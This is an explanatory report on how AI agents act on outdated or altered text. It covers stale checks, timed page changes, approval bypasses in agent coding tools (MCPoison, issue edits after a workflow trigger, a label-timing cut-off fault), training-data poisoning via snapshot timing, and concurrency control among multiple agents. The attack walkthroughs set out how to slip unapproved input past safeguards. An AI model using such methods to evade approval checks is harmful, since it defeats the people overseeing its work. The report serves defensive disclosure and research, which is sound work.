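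Xu built a similar check for desktop agents, which compares the screen and the list of open windows with how they were when the agent looked. In tests with Claude, it caught all 180 visible changes, added less than 0.1 seconds of delay and raised no false alarms in 30 ordinary trials. Thirty trials are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of 5%, since at that rate there would be about a one in five chance of seeing none. The check also missed practically all of another 45 changes, which altered what a web page did but not how it looked. A check can find changes only in the things it compares. If the refund page links to a separate list of products that customers cannot return, comparing the refund page with its earlier text will not reveal that someone has edited the list.

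Browser makers can bring the check closer to the action than an outside program can. The code of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, includes a check for agents that compares the live page and browser with the agent's last observation. The check runs immediately before the action, in the same uninterrupted sequence, so the browser's own state cannot change in between. If the check fails, Chromium logs the failure and returns an error instead of acting. This is close to one of Jiang and colleagues' recommendations, an interface through which an agent submits an action with a condition and the browser acts only if the condition still holds.

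### After the check fails

When an agent's action fails a check, making the agent reason again from the start can make things worse. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, gave agents simple tasks on a changing screen, such as clicking a drifting balloon. When the balloon moved at 2 pixels per second, the agent's original click hit it in all 100 trials. When the software detected the movement and made the model start again, the click missed in all 100, because the balloon drifted further during the extra thinking time. At 4 pixels per second, both approaches always failed. When the software instead kept the decision to click and took the balloon's position from the latest screenshot, the click hit every time at both speeds.

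At higher speeds, Chen and Wang held the response time constant and changed only which screenshot supplied the position. Success rose from 0% to 100%, so the difference came from the age of the information, not the agent's speed.

Starting again worked well when a value changed once and then stayed the same. It succeeded in 98 of 100 trials with a login code that changed in this way. Most wiki pages change this way too, so an agent that finds a policy has changed usually has time to start again. Updating a value in a finished decision is quicker, but it works only if the decision is still right. In another task, a trading signal reversed while the model was thinking, so the agent needed a new decision. In office work, an agent can replace a customer's old delivery address in an order with the new one, but a lower refund limit may mean that it should not issue the refund at all.

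The software's explanation for blocking an action also affects whether an agent tries it again. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) blocked actions that a change had made unsafe and recorded whether four small models retried them. When the message said only that the version had changed and included a copy of the record that could be out of date, the models retried in 48.2% of cases. When the message included the current state instead, they retried in 26.6%. The rate was 5.2% when the message explained that a required condition had failed, and 1.6% when it named the condition and gave the current value. A bare change notice from the Model Context Protocol would give a model even less information than the first of these messages.

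### Is a shorter gap a safe one?

Most of these defences make the gap shorter without closing it. Whether that is enough depends on what causes the change. Suppose that people edit a page at random times, on average λ times per second, and that the gap lasts w seconds. The chance of at least one edit during the gap is:

1 − e^(−λw)

If people edit a page about once a day, the chance that it changes between the check and the action is roughly 1 in 290 for a gap of five minutes and 1 in 660,000 for a gap of 0.13 seconds. A very short gap would be safe enough for nearly any purpose if all editors were honest and their edits came at random times.

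But many changes are not randomly timed. The advertisement on the Forbes page loads shortly after the visitor arrives, just when an agent is planning its first click. An attacker who controls a page can also choose when to change it. Jiang and colleagues tested whether an attacker could time a change to fall within the gap of about 0.13 seconds that remained after validation. In their simplified model, the attacker's best chance is the length of the gap divided by the spread in the agent's planning time, or 2.6% when planning takes between 10 and 15 seconds. In practice, two ways of timing the change succeeded 2 and 3 times in 1,000 attempts.

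Jiang and colleagues conclude that the remaining risk is low, which is fair for a single visit. But with a 2 in 1,000 chance per attempt, an attacker who could try 350 times would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. The protection comes partly from the model's irregular planning time. A model whose planning always took about the same time would be easier to attack, even with the same gap of 0.13 seconds.

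Zheng and colleagues tested the question more directly by running sixteen operations, such as granting someone a role or deleting a file, on a real database. One safeguard reread the record, checked that the action was still allowed, and then wrote the change in a separate step. All of this normally took about 0.3 milliseconds. When other programs edited the records at random times, unsafe writes never exceeded 0.2% with this safeguard, even with sixteen programs each making 20 edits a second. Writing without any check was unsafe in up to 66% of attempts.

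The researchers then placed the change exactly between the check and the write. Unsafe writes rose to 45.5% of all trials, the same as with no check at all. Every harmful change got through, since the other trials had only a harmless change or none. A short gap therefore protects well against accidental changes, but not at all against a change that lands inside it. Real attackers rarely time a change that precisely, so 45.5% is a worst case.

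When the database tested the condition and made the change as one operation, none of the harmful changes got through. Every harmless change also passed, because the safeguard tested whether the action was still allowed, not whether anything had changed. Zheng and colleagues also tried checking the record's version number, which blocked the action after any edit, harmless or not. Pre-execution validation for browsers has a similar drawback, because it stops for any change it records.

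A joined operation still checks only the conditions written into it. Zheng and colleagues tested five more hazards that their conditions did not cover, such as an approval that had expired since the agent read it, and the safeguard never blocked any of them.

It also needs the condition and the action to be in the same system, but companies often keep them in separate ones. The refund limit is on a wiki, and the payment system that issues the refund cannot read it. Zheng and colleagues tested a setup like this, in which one system confirmed the permission and another then made the change. With random timing, at most 0.5% of writes were unsafe. When someone withdrew the permission just after the check, the write still went ahead, which made 9.1% of all trials unsafe. The researchers recommend that the system making the change confirm the decision itself as it writes. For refunds, the payment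 system would have to look up the current limit at the moment it pays.

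## How have people changed text after an agent's task or tool was approved?

A payment system that looks up the refund limit as it pays confirms the limit but not the request, which someone may have approved minutes or months earlier. An approval is a check, so the TOCTOU fault can also occur between the approval and the work. Security researchers reported three faults of this kind in AI coding tools in 2025 and 2026. In each, an authorized person had approved something, and the software could then use text that this person had never seen.

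### A configuration that kept its name

The simplest case comes from Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. A Cursor project can include a configuration file that lists MCP servers, with a name for each server and the command that starts it on the user's computer. Developers often keep this file in the project's shared repository, where anyone with write access can edit it.

Cursor asked the user to approve each entry when it first appeared. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, found that Cursor linked this approval to the entry's name, not its contents. If someone later changed the command, Cursor ran the new one without asking, and did so each time the user opened the project. The researchers, who work for the security company Check Point, called the fault MCPoison. Developers' computers often hold private source code and passwords for cloud services, so a harmful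 command could do a lot of damage.

The path names in Bishop and Dilger's Unix example had the same weakness, but the Unix program was exposed only briefly. Cursor's approvals did not expire, so an approval given in March would still have covered a command someone wrote in June.

Check Point reported the fault on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes did not mention the fault, but Charikov and colleagues tested the new version and found it fixed. Cursor now shows the approval prompt again after any change to an entry, even an added space, and does not run the changed entry until the user accepts it.

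Asking for approval again after someone adds a space is crude, much like the version-number check that Zheng and colleagues tried. It suits configuration files, because people rarely edit them and a single changed word can matter a great deal. It would work badly for a busy ticket, where every new comment would send the agent back for another approval. Users who see a prompt after every cosmetic edit may also stop reading the prompts.

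### An issue edited after the request

Anthropic's GitHub action runs its coding agent, Claude Code, inside a repository's automated workflows. Typically, someone starts the workflow by mentioning Claude in an issue or a comment, and the agent reads the issue and acts on it. By default, the agent can read and change the repository's code, issues and workflow files. Because this access is so broad, the action normally accepts requests only from people with permission to write to the repository.

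RyotaK (2026), in *Poisoning Claude Code*, reported that this check covered who opened the issue but not its text. The agent fetched the issue only after the workflow had started, so anyone with permission to edit issues could change the text before the fetch. The agent would then treat the changed text as a trusted user's request, because a trusted user had opened the issue.

People who can edit other people's issues are usually insiders, but RyotaK of GMO Flatt Security also found that a sample workflow published by Anthropic could leak to outsiders a credential that allows such edits. Many repositories had copied the sample. Together, the two faults could have given an outsider write access to a whole repository.

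Anthropic's fix, which seems to have arrived in parts, makes the action ignore text edited after the workflow is triggered. Anthropic's *Claude Code Action* describes a filter, already present in version 1.0.3, that leaves out comments and reviews edited after the trigger. NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code-action v1.0.45* lists a later change that takes the original text from the message GitHub sent when the event happened. Nobody can edit that message afterwards, so the agent can still work on the request as it stood when the trusted user made it.

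RyotaK reported the problems with the workflows in January 2026, and several rounds of fixes and new ways around them followed between February and April. Anthropic rated the vulnerabilities as a group 7.8 out of 10 on a common severity scale. The fixes are in version 1.0.94 and later.

RyotaK demonstrated an attack on Anthropic's own action only in test repositories, and The Hacker News found no public sign that anyone had used it against a live target. In February 2026, attackers exploited a similar misconfiguration at Cline, which makes another coding agent. They published an unauthorised version of Cline's software, which stayed available for about eight hours. But Cline's workflow already accepted text from untrusted people, so the attackers didn't need to change anything after an approval.

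A fix for late edits would not have helped Cline, because the harmful text was there before the agent started. RyotaK has reported around 50 ways to get past Claude Code's permission system, and advises against opening these workflows to anyone without write access.

### A cut-off taken from the wrong event

Software can ignore text written after an approval only if it knows when the approval happened. Jha's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* describes a case where the software could get that time wrong. The security company CodeAnt AI examined version 1.0.185 of the same action and reported the fault to Anthropic in August 2026.

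Here a maintainer approves the work by putting a particular label on an issue. The action checked that the person who applied the label could write to the repository. It then left out any comment that someone had posted or edited after the label. Let m(c) be the time when a comment c last changed, and let tₐ be the time of the maintainer's approval. The intended rule was:

include c ⇔ m(c) ≤ tₐ

For labels, the action had to look up the time in the issue's history. It took the newest event with the same label, whoever had caused it. Let L be the set of times at which anyone applied that label to the issue. The rule in practice was:

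include c ⇔ m(c) ≤ max L

The two rules give the same result as long as the maintainer's event is the newest. But people with GitHub's "triage" role, who can manage issues but not change code, can also apply labels. A newer event from one of them moved the cut-off later, so comments that the maintainer could not have seen when approving the work counted as part of it.

Jha tested this with the action's released code, a local repository and simulated GitHub replies. The maintainer asked the agent to copy a value from the discussion into a file and publish the change. The table shows what happened to a comment posted after the approval.

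| Label events in the issue's history | Late comment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The maintainer's only | Left out | The agent wrote no file |
| A later one with a different label | Left out | No file containing the late value |
| A later one with the same label, from a triage user | Included | The agent published the late value |
| The same, but the action also matches the person | Left out | No file containing the late value |

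The main comparisons gave the same results three times in a row. Jha fixed the order of events in advance, so the tests show that the fault was real but not how easily someone could get the timing right on GitHub. Exploiting the fault also required a repository that used labels in this way and a collaborator with the triage role. Anthropic rated its severity 7.5, which is high but not critical.

The late comment in these tests contained a value but no instruction, which matters because models sometimes recognise planted instructions. The Hacker News describes an automated attack in February 2026 in which Claude, working as a code reviewer, spotted instructions in an altered configuration file and refused to follow them. The agent in Jha's test had nothing suspicious to refuse, and it did exactly what the maintainer had asked, using a value the maintainer had never seen.

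Both of the action's checks worked correctly: the maintainer had permission, and the filter removed everything after the time it was given. The problem was that the permission and the time belonged to different events. Jha concludes that approving an agent's job means deciding what the job may read as well as who may start it. If an approval covers only the person, everyone else who can edit the record can still change the input.

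Jha recommends carrying the identity of one event from the approval through to the agent's work. Matching the person helps but is not enough, since the same maintainer might apply a label twice. The action could also ignore any event after it received the job, and stop if more than one event matches.

It is unclear whether Anthropic has fixed this. Anthropic confirmed the finding on 13 August 2026, but CodeAnt's latest published status, dated 24 August, lists no confirmed fixed version. *Claude Code Action Bug*, a second CodeAnt account, by Sood, gives the same status. In the meantime, Jha suggests letting only people with write access apply the label and having someone review the agent's output before other software uses it.

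### Should the agent see anything written after the approval?

GitHub's Copilot agent gets a snapshot of an issue, whereas using a cut-off means trying to reconstruct how the issue looked at one moment from a record that people are still editing. According to Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks*, Copilot receives the issue's title, description and existing comments when someone assigns it the issue, but does not see later comments on the issue. People who want to add something have to comment on the pull request, the proposed code change that Copilot opens.

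With a snapshot, software doesn't have to work out afterwards which comments came first, so it can't make a mistake like the one Jha found. But Copilot also misses honest corrections. Suppose a support manager assigns an agent a ticket that says to refund claims of up to $200, and two minutes later the finance manager comments that the limit is now $100. An agent working from a snapshot would still use the $200 limit.

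A cut-off has the same drawback when it works properly, because it also leaves out the finance manager's comment. It can also lose earlier information. Suppose a colleague warned before the approval that one customer's claim was a duplicate, then corrected a typo in the warning after the agent started. A filter based on the time of the last edit would drop the whole comment, while a snapshot would keep the original warning.

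The snapshot looks better in both respects, but it is not always available. GitHub runs both the issue tracker and Copilot, so it can give Copilot the whole discussion at the moment of assignment. Anthropic's action receives a message about the event that started it and has to fetch the other comments separately. Saving a copy as soon as the message arrives would shorten the delay between the event and the copy, but not remove it.

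Both products let people send corrections by another route. Copilot acts on comments on its pull request, but only from people with write permission. With Anthropic's action, someone with write access can mention Claude in a new comment, which starts another run with a later cut-off. In both cases, a correction has to pass the same sort of check as the original request. This is a sensible way to let in the finance manager and keep out a stranger, but it slows down people with useful information and no write access. For example, a customer who notices a mistake in their own bug report would need someone on the project to pass the correction on.

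Human review is another safeguard against corrections that Copilot misses. Its pull requests start as drafts, and a person must approve them before the code is merged. Microsoft adds that the developer who asked for the work cannot approve it. A reviewer who goes back to the issue may notice a comment that Copilot never saw. A refund is harder to reverse than a draft, and an agent that issues refunds has no review step unless someone builds one.

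Software can also stop when something changes. GitHub Security Lab, GitHub's security research team, describes an action that deploys code without an AI agent. The action stops with a warning if someone adds a commit after a person orders the deployment but before it happens. This keeps the software from using unapproved code or ignoring someone's correction. But somebody then has to review the change and give the order again, so an agent that worked this way might rarely get started on a busy issue.

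| What the agent works from | Misleading text added after approval | Honest correction added after approval |
|---|---|---|
| Live text with no cut-off | Reaches the agent | Reaches the agent |
| Live text with a cut-off | Stays out if the cut-off is right | Missed, and an edited comment may disappear completely |
| Snapshot at assignment | Stays out | Missed unless an authorised person sends it by another route |
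| Nothing, if the text has changed | Stops the work | Stops the work until someone approves again |

The right choice depends partly on what the text is for. A request should stay as it was when someone approved it, because the approval applied to that wording, but a refund limit should be current when the agent pays. An agent could work from a snapshot of the ticket and still have the payment system look up the limit. In the example, the agent would miss the finance manager's comment but still could not pay more than $100, provided she had also changed the limit in the system that the payment software reads.

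A snapshot taken at assignment may also differ from what the approver read if someone edits the ticket in between. To catch such an edit, the software would have to record which version it showed the approver and compare it with the version it gives the agent.

### When the snapshot itself is bad

A snapshot preserves whatever the record contained when someone took it, including errors that other people were about to correct. Before agents worked on tickets, Carlini and colleagues studied this problem in the large public collections of text and images that developers use to train AI models (*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, 2023).

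Publishers of image collections often distribute a list of web addresses, and developers download the images themselves, sometimes years later. By then a website may have a new owner and show something different at the same address. As with MCPoison, people trusted a name whose contents could change. Carlini and colleagues recommended publishing a content hash for each image, so that developers can check whether their download matches what the publisher saw. The drawback is similar to that of Cursor's repeated prompts, because websites resize and compress images for ordinary reasons, and a hash check rejects those copies too.

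Developers usually train on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia rather than on the live site. Volunteers often undo bad edits quickly, but a snapshot taken before they do keeps the bad text. Carlini and colleagues found that the timing of snapshots was predictable enough for someone to make a bad edit just before one was taken. Checking a hash doesn't prevent this, because it only confirms that the developer received the same snapshot that Wikipedia published. The researchers suggested making the timing less predictable, or leaving recent edits out of snapshots until editors have had time to review them.

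Official guidance has since adopted these ideas. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which NIST published in January 2024, recommends that data providers publish hashes and that people who download the data check them. *AI Data Security*, which security agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand published in May 2025, recommends hashes for data that a collection lists by web address. For sites like Wikipedia, it recommends taking snapshots of pages in a random order, or freezing edits long enough to review them before releasing the snapshot.

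A waiting period could also protect an agent that reads a company wiki. If the agent used only text that had been unchanged for a day, colleagues would have time to notice a dishonest edit and undo it. But in the original refund example, where the finance manager's edit was honest, this rule would have kept the agent using the old $200 limit until the next morning.

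## Can locking and version checks keep several agents consistent?

In the refund example, the agent read the policy page but did not change it. Many agents also write to the records they read, and companies now often run several agents at once on the same repository or set of documents. An agent can then act on facts that another has just changed, or overwrite another's work. Decades ago, database programmers worked out rules to prevent both problems, called concurrency control. The rules still give correct results when agents follow them, but the programmers assumed that each task would be short and easy to repeat.

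### Stale reads and lost updates

*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) gives a hypothetical example, based on a published design for a travel-booking system, in which several agents book a trip. The flight agent reads in a shared record that the trip is on 14 June and spends several seconds drafting the reservation. Meanwhile, the user changes the date to 21 June through another agent. The flight agent then books 14 June. The booking contradicts the record, even though no agent made a mistake and no software failed.

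This is a stale read, in which an agent acts on a value that someone has since replaced. Khan calls the result "stale generation" and defines it precisely. Suppose agent A reads an item at time r and saves its own work at time w, and agent B saves a new value for the item at time u. Stale generation occurs when:

r < u < w and the value A read ≠ the value B saved

The first part describes the familiar TOCTOU gap. The second excludes edits that leave the value as it was.

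A lost update occurs when one writer's save overwrites another writer's change. Suppose the trip record is a single document that holds both the date and the flight number. The flight agent reads the document, the user changes the date from 14 June to 21 June, and the agent then adds a flight number to its copy and saves the whole document. The date goes back to 14 June without any error message. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the same problem with two agents that improve different functions in one code file, where the later save discards the earlier agent's work. A stale read leaves the right date in the record, but after a lost update someone has to look for it in old revisions, if the software keeps any.

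### Three classic remedies

Locking is the oldest remedy. Under two-phase locking, an agent takes a shared lock on an item before reading it and an exclusive lock before changing it, and keeps its locks until it has finished. While an item has a shared lock, other agents can read it but not change it. In Khan's example, the user's change would have to wait until the flight agent had made its booking, so the outcome would be the same as if the two had worked one after the other. Database researchers call such an outcome serializable, and it is their usual standard of correctness.

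However, the traveller would still have a flight on 14 June. The outcome is serializable because the date was correct when the agent booked. Locking helps in one way, since whoever changes the date afterwards can see that the booking also needs changing, but only if they check for one.

Locks can also cause deadlock. If the flight agent and the hotel agent both hold shared locks on the trip record and both try to change it, each waits for the other to release its lock. The software then has to pick one agent, undo its work and make it start again.

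In 1981, H. T. Kung and John Robinson proposed an alternative called optimistic concurrency control. Everyone works without locks, and the software checks for conflicts at the end. Suppose the flight agent reads version 7 of the trip record and the user then saves version 8. When the agent tries to finish, the software finds that version 7 is out of date and rejects the work. The agent starts again and books the right flight, on 21 June, but has wasted its first draft. If nobody had changed the record, the check would have added almost no work.

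Under the third remedy, snapshot isolation, the database keeps old versions and shows each task the data as it stood when the task began. The flight agent can't see a mixture of old and new, such as the old date with a new hotel, and its reading never delays anyone else's writing. When the task ends, the software rejects it if someone else has changed an item it is also trying to change. The ordinary form does not check items that the task only read. If the flight agent reads the trip record but saves its booking in a separate list, it can still book 14 June from a consistent snapshot. Khan confirmed with a model checker, a program that searches through possible sequences of events, that a correct snapshot does not rule out stale generation. A stricter form, serializable snapshot isolation, also takes account of what each task read.

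### Version checks in everyday software

Version checks are common outside databases too. HTTP, the protocol programs use to exchange data with web servers, lets a server label each version of a record with an entity tag, a short code that changes when the record does. In a conditional write, a program sends its change along with the tag of the copy it started from, and the server saves the change only if the tag still matches. If someone else has saved in the meantime, the server rejects the change and returns an error. Wikis do something similar for people. If someone saves a Wikipedia page while another person is editing it, the software tries to merge the two edits. If they overlap, it shows the second person an edit conflict to resolve by hand.

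Some agent software has similar checks. Khan says that the developers of AutoGen, a framework for building groups of agents, adopted entity tags in their work on saving agents' state. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes DeLM, a system in which each coding agent has its own copy of the files and can import files that other agents have published. The import command does not overwrite local changes it cannot account for, and leaves the agent to reconcile the two versions.

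Most of these checks cover only the record that the agent is saving. They prevent lost updates but not stale reads of other records. If the flight agent saves its booking in a list that nobody else has changed, the list's entity tag still matches, and the server accepts a booking for the wrong day.

To catch this, the software has to track everything the agent relied on. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) proposes that each action declare what it read, what it will write and which versions it depends on. This is hard to do well because agents mostly reuse text they fetched in earlier steps, as *S-Bus* found, and the server receives no request when they do.

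### How often did agents use stale data in Khan's tests?

Khan ran groups of GPT-4o agents on three small workloads, with 100 sessions of each. In the first, an editor and a reviewer both read a document and then each saved a different version. Both agents always read before either wrote, so stale generation was certain to occur in 100% of sessions, and it did. In the second, a planner wrote a plan and an executor carried it out. Khan designed this workload to avoid stale generation, which occurred in 1% of sessions. In the third, a reporter wrote a ticket, a triager read it and set a priority, and an engineer read both and wrote a resolution. Stale generation occurred in 35% of these sessions, the only one of the three rates that Khan's design did not largely determine in advance.

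Khan then repeated the sessions with and without protection. The table shows how often stale generation occurred.

| Workload | No protection | Locking | Snapshot isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit and review | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Plan and execute | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Triage | 33% | 0% | 3% |

Khan's version of snapshot isolation was stricter than the ordinary kind because it checked everything the agent had read, but it ran the check only when the agent saved something. In the three triage sessions that it missed, the reporter wrote the ticket twice, and the triager read the first version and passed its decision on without saving anything. No check ran, so the engineer received a decision based on the old ticket. The same problem affects an ordinary assistant that reads a policy page and answers a question in a chat. It never writes to the wiki, so a check that runs at the time of writing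 will not protect the person who asked.

Both methods also had zero stale reviews in the editing workload, but only because they saved no reviews. They rejected the reviewer's work in every session and did not run it again.

Not every stale read matters, either. Khan reran some of the agents with the up-to-date value to see whether their decisions changed. The reviewer's decision changed in all 43 cases and the engineer's in 18 of 33. The editor's changed in none of 100, because the editor wrote much the same text whatever it had read. Software that rejects every stale read would therefore waste a lot of the editor's work.

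Khan also looked for the fault in sessions not designed to produce it. It appeared in 90 of 100 sessions in which agents planned and carried out work in a shared workspace, and in none of 500 sessions across five designs without a shared workspace. It also did not appear in 600 published logs of multi-agent runs, though Khan could not convert the other half of that collection into a form the software could check. Most of the systems in these logs pass messages instead of editing a shared record, so the logs provide little evidence about agents on a wiki.

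### Lost updates in deployed software

Khan found better evidence of lost updates in real use of deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance. In May 2026, someone reported that its to-do list vanished when the agents finished working. A later step had sent an update with an empty to-do list, which replaced the existing one. deer-flow runs on LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents, which by default keeps only the latest value of each item it stores. Khan reproduced the loss on an unmodified copy of LangGraph, where two to-do items disappeared. Both survived when Khan added the developers' own rule for merging updates.

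That rule then clashed with another component, which had defined the same list differently. Removing the rule would have brought back the first fault. The fix for a single list is simple, but every component that writes to the list has to follow it.

Letta, another agent system, lets several agents share a block of memory. According to its documentation, simultaneous edits can lose updates. Six times, Khan asked four agents at once to read a shared plan and add their next step. Of the 24 additions, 18 disappeared, which is what would happen if only one agent's addition survived each time. These updates were lost even though Letta gives each agent the current text before every step, so a system that repairs stale text in each agent's context would not prevent such losses either.

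Khan sorts systems into five levels according to which faults they rule out:

- Level 0 rules out none of them. LangGraph's default is at this level.
- Level 1 rules out stale generation.
- Level 2 also rules out results that rest on withdrawn work, as when one agent cancels a plan and another keeps what it built on the plan.
- Level 3 also rules out actions that take effect in the wrong order.
- Level 4 also rules out calls to a tool that someone removed after the agent chose it.

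Khan used verification software to prove that a design can reach each level. The order is partly for convenience, since the four faults could come in any of 24 orders, and a fault higher on the list is not necessarily worse.

The level 3 fault is easy to produce. LangGraph's standard component for running tools starts them all at once when a model calls several together. Khan gave models five tools for launching a service, from creating the database to letting in live traffic, and simulated the time each tool took. GPT-4o mini called several tools together in all 30 of its turns, and in 22 of them the steps took effect in the wrong order. In some runs, the software sent live traffic to a database that did not exist yet. The conversation log still listed the steps in the right order, so checking it would not have revealed the fault. Claude Haiku 4.5 called one tool at a time and never had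 the problem. Running the tools one after another fixed it for every model.

### The case against both locks and restarts

Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CoAgent* that both locking and optimistic control suit agents badly. An agent may hold a lock for minutes while it thinks and others wait. It also tends to read widely before it starts, so it locks many things it will never change. Optimistic control avoids the waiting, but an agent can lose all its work on a task because of a single conflict at the end.

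Their other objection is about live systems. Optimistic control keeps changes in a private copy until the final check. But when an agent repairs a running server, the change takes effect immediately, and the agent needs to see the result before it can continue. Locking has a similar problem when it has to undo an agent's work to break a deadlock. The objection applies less to wikis and documents, which software can copy and restore fairly easily.

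Lyu and colleagues illustrate the problem with two agents on a live cluster of servers. A faulty update has left three services running bad software. Agent A lists the services and repairs them. Agent B sets up a trial copy of one of them, with whatever software the original is running. A makes its list before the trial copy exists, and B copies the bad software before A repairs it. Both agents report success, but the trial copy still has the bad software and is ready to receive real users. If the agents had worked one after the other, in either order, the trial copy would have had good software. Assigning each agent different services to change would not have helped, because they were already changing different ones.

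The CoAgent system gives each agent a place in an order before the work starts. When an agent reads something, it sees changes by agents ahead of it in the order but not by those behind. Changes take effect immediately. If one arrives late, the software undoes the changes that should have come after it, applies the late one, and then redoes the others in order. If an agent changes something that a later agent has already read, the later agent receives a notice with the new value. It then decides whether its plan still holds and corrects only the affected parts.

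Notices go only from earlier agents to later ones, because otherwise two agents could keep correcting each other forever. For example, if one agent has to set x to half of y and the other has to set y to half of x, each agent's correction would require the other to make a new one.

Lyu and colleagues took ten tasks from benchmarks for office work and server maintenance, and for each they wrote a second task designed to conflict with it. They ran each pair ten times with DeepSeek V4 Flash. The table shows the average speed compared with running the two agents one after the other, and the time for one run of the server example.

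| Method | Average speed | Server example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 1× | 50.2 s | Correct, and the standard for the others |
| No coordination | About 1.5× | 31.8 s | Correct in only 13% of all trials |
| Two-phase locking | 1.04× | 53.1 s | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Optimistic control | 0.93× | 63.7 s | 0.95 restarts per trial and 1.83 times the tokens |
| CoAgent | 1.4× | 32.8 s | Within about 5% of the standard, with 1.15 times the tokens |

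In the server example, optimistic control threw away about 32 seconds of agent B's work, although only one detail was wrong. With CoAgent, B received the notice, saw that the trial copy had the wrong software, and corrected it with one command.

The approach relies on agents responding properly when told of a change, which they often failed to do in the Concord experiments. CoAgent's agents misjudged a notice in only 5 of 100 trials. One likely reason is that CoAgent's notices included the new value, whereas Concord's alerts only named the file. CoAgent's tasks were also short, so the agent had less of its own earlier reasoning to revise.

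These results probably overstate CoAgent's advantage somewhat. Lyu and colleagues compared it with their own versions of locking and optimistic control, both of which made an agent that lost a conflict restart its whole task. They also chose pairs of tasks that were bound to conflict. If agents rarely touched the same records, optimistic control would seldom need to restart a task.

CoAgent also needs every change to go through tools that declare what they read and write and, where possible, how to undo the change. An agent that can type any command does not meet this condition, so Lyu and colleagues added a second agent that writes suitable tools on request. A person who edits the page in a browser does not meet it either, so CoAgent could miss that edit, as Concord could.

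Even when CoAgent works as intended, the chosen order may not suit the user. Suppose it ran Khan's travel agents. If the agent that changes the date came first, the flight agent would receive a notice and switch to 21 June. If the flight agent came first, it would receive no notice of the change, and the booking for 14 June would count as correct.

### Checking each write

A system can also keep version checks but reject less work when they fail. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, do this with STORM, which lets several coding agents share one set of files. Every file has a version number. STORM accepts a write only if:

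for every file the agent has read, the version it read = the current version

The rule covers files the agent only read as well as the one it is changing, so it catches both stale reads and lost updates. When STORM rejects a write, the agent receives the current text of the file, a comparison with the version it had read, and a list of the other files that have changed. The agent then retries that write and keeps the rest of its work. After a conflict, and only then, STORM also briefly locks the file for that agent so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's writes.

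The usual alternative is to give each agent a separate copy of the repository, called a worktree, and merge the copies at the end. Liu, Chen and colleagues compared the two approaches on Commit0-Lite, a benchmark of 16 code repositories that agents have to complete. The table shows the average share of tests that the finished code passed in each repository.

| Model | One agent | Four agents, separate copies | Four agents, STORM |
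|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.4% | 63.8% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 75.3% | 57.4% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.2% | 44.0% | 63.2% |

STORM beat separate copies with every model, but a single agent did better than STORM with two of the three. STORM came first with all three models when the researchers counted every test equally, which gives more weight to large repositories. More agents seem to help mainly when there is enough work to divide. With Claude, the four STORM agents and their manager cost $292, while the paper's figures imply about $66 for the single agent. Most of the difference probably comes from running more agents, since separate copies cost about $210.

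Yang and colleagues had more success with separate copies when they tested CAID, the worktree method that STORM's developers used for comparison. Agents with separate copies scored 63.3%, against 55.5% for agents sharing one workspace and 57.2% for a single agent. The shared workspace in that test was not STORM, so the two results don't contradict each other. Separate copies seem to work better than sharing files without good checks, but worse than sharing them with checks on every write.

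Under STORM's strict rule, an agent that has read 50 files can have a write rejected because someone corrected a typo in one of them. STORM also treats each file as a unit, so two agents that change different functions in the same file will conflict. *ATM* (2026) proposes deciding before each write whether edits to separate parts of a file are compatible, and refusing the write when the evidence is unclear.

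### Merging and never overwriting

*CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) avoids rejecting edits by using conflict-free replicated data types (CRDTs), which are data structures designed so that all copies end up the same whatever order the edits arrive in. Online document editors use them to let people type at the same time. Agents never wait for a lock on the text, and every edit merges.

This guarantees that the copies agree, but not that the text makes sense. If two agents each define the same function, the software will keep both definitions. Pugachev estimates that 5–10% of runs had conflicts of this kind, based on a preliminary check of 60 of the 600 runs. The paper also gives rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones. These are inconsistent with an overall rate of 5–10% if they measure the same thing, so the true figure is uncertain.

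Working in parallel did not reliably save time either. When up to five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents built small web applications, working in parallel made one task 21.1% faster and another 39.4% slower than working in sequence. The agents wrote much more code in parallel, which explains part of the delay. A model that graded the results rated the code's quality 7.7% lower. In the travel example, a CRDT would make sure that everyone's copy of the trip record showed the same date, but the flight agent could still book the date it had read earlier.

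DeLM prevents overwriting in a simpler way, because its agents never edit shared entries. They add findings to a common log, and an agent that discovers a mistake adds a correction. The software also lets only one agent at a time claim each task, which is a kind of lock that stops agents from duplicating work without stopping anyone from reading.

On ten long tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, two DeLM agents using GPT-6 Astra reached 85.0% accuracy, compared with 71.7% for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, using the same model. The two agents took about two thirds as long as Codex but cost roughly 50% more per task. Four agents were faster than two but scored 3–4 points lower, partly because a mistake in one shared result could spread to several agents' solutions. An agent sees a correction only when it rereads the log, which Mao and colleagues instruct agents to do before starting a new part of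 the problem and before submitting. A flight agent that followed this rule would probably find the new date if the user had recorded it by then.

### Can agents afford locks and restarts?

Khan concludes that preventing stale generation adds a modest cost. In the triage sessions, locking raised the average cost on GPT-4o by 62%, from about 0.32 to 0.52 cents. On Claude Sonnet 4.5 it raised the cost by 124%, and the typical session took about twice as long. Locking added little or no cost in the other two workloads. Snapshot isolation showed no clear extra cost in any workload, although a more sensitive comparison showed about 8% more tokens in one of them. Khan labels the snapshot isolation costs as serializable snapshot isolation, but also writes that the pilot did not include that stricter form. The figures therefore probably describe the version that allowed stale generation in 3% of triage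 sessions.

Some of this economy comes from the rejected work that nobody repeated. A separate test with GPT-4o mini did include the cost of trying again. Let a be the share of attempts that the software rejected. The extra tokens were close to:

0.1% + 108% × a

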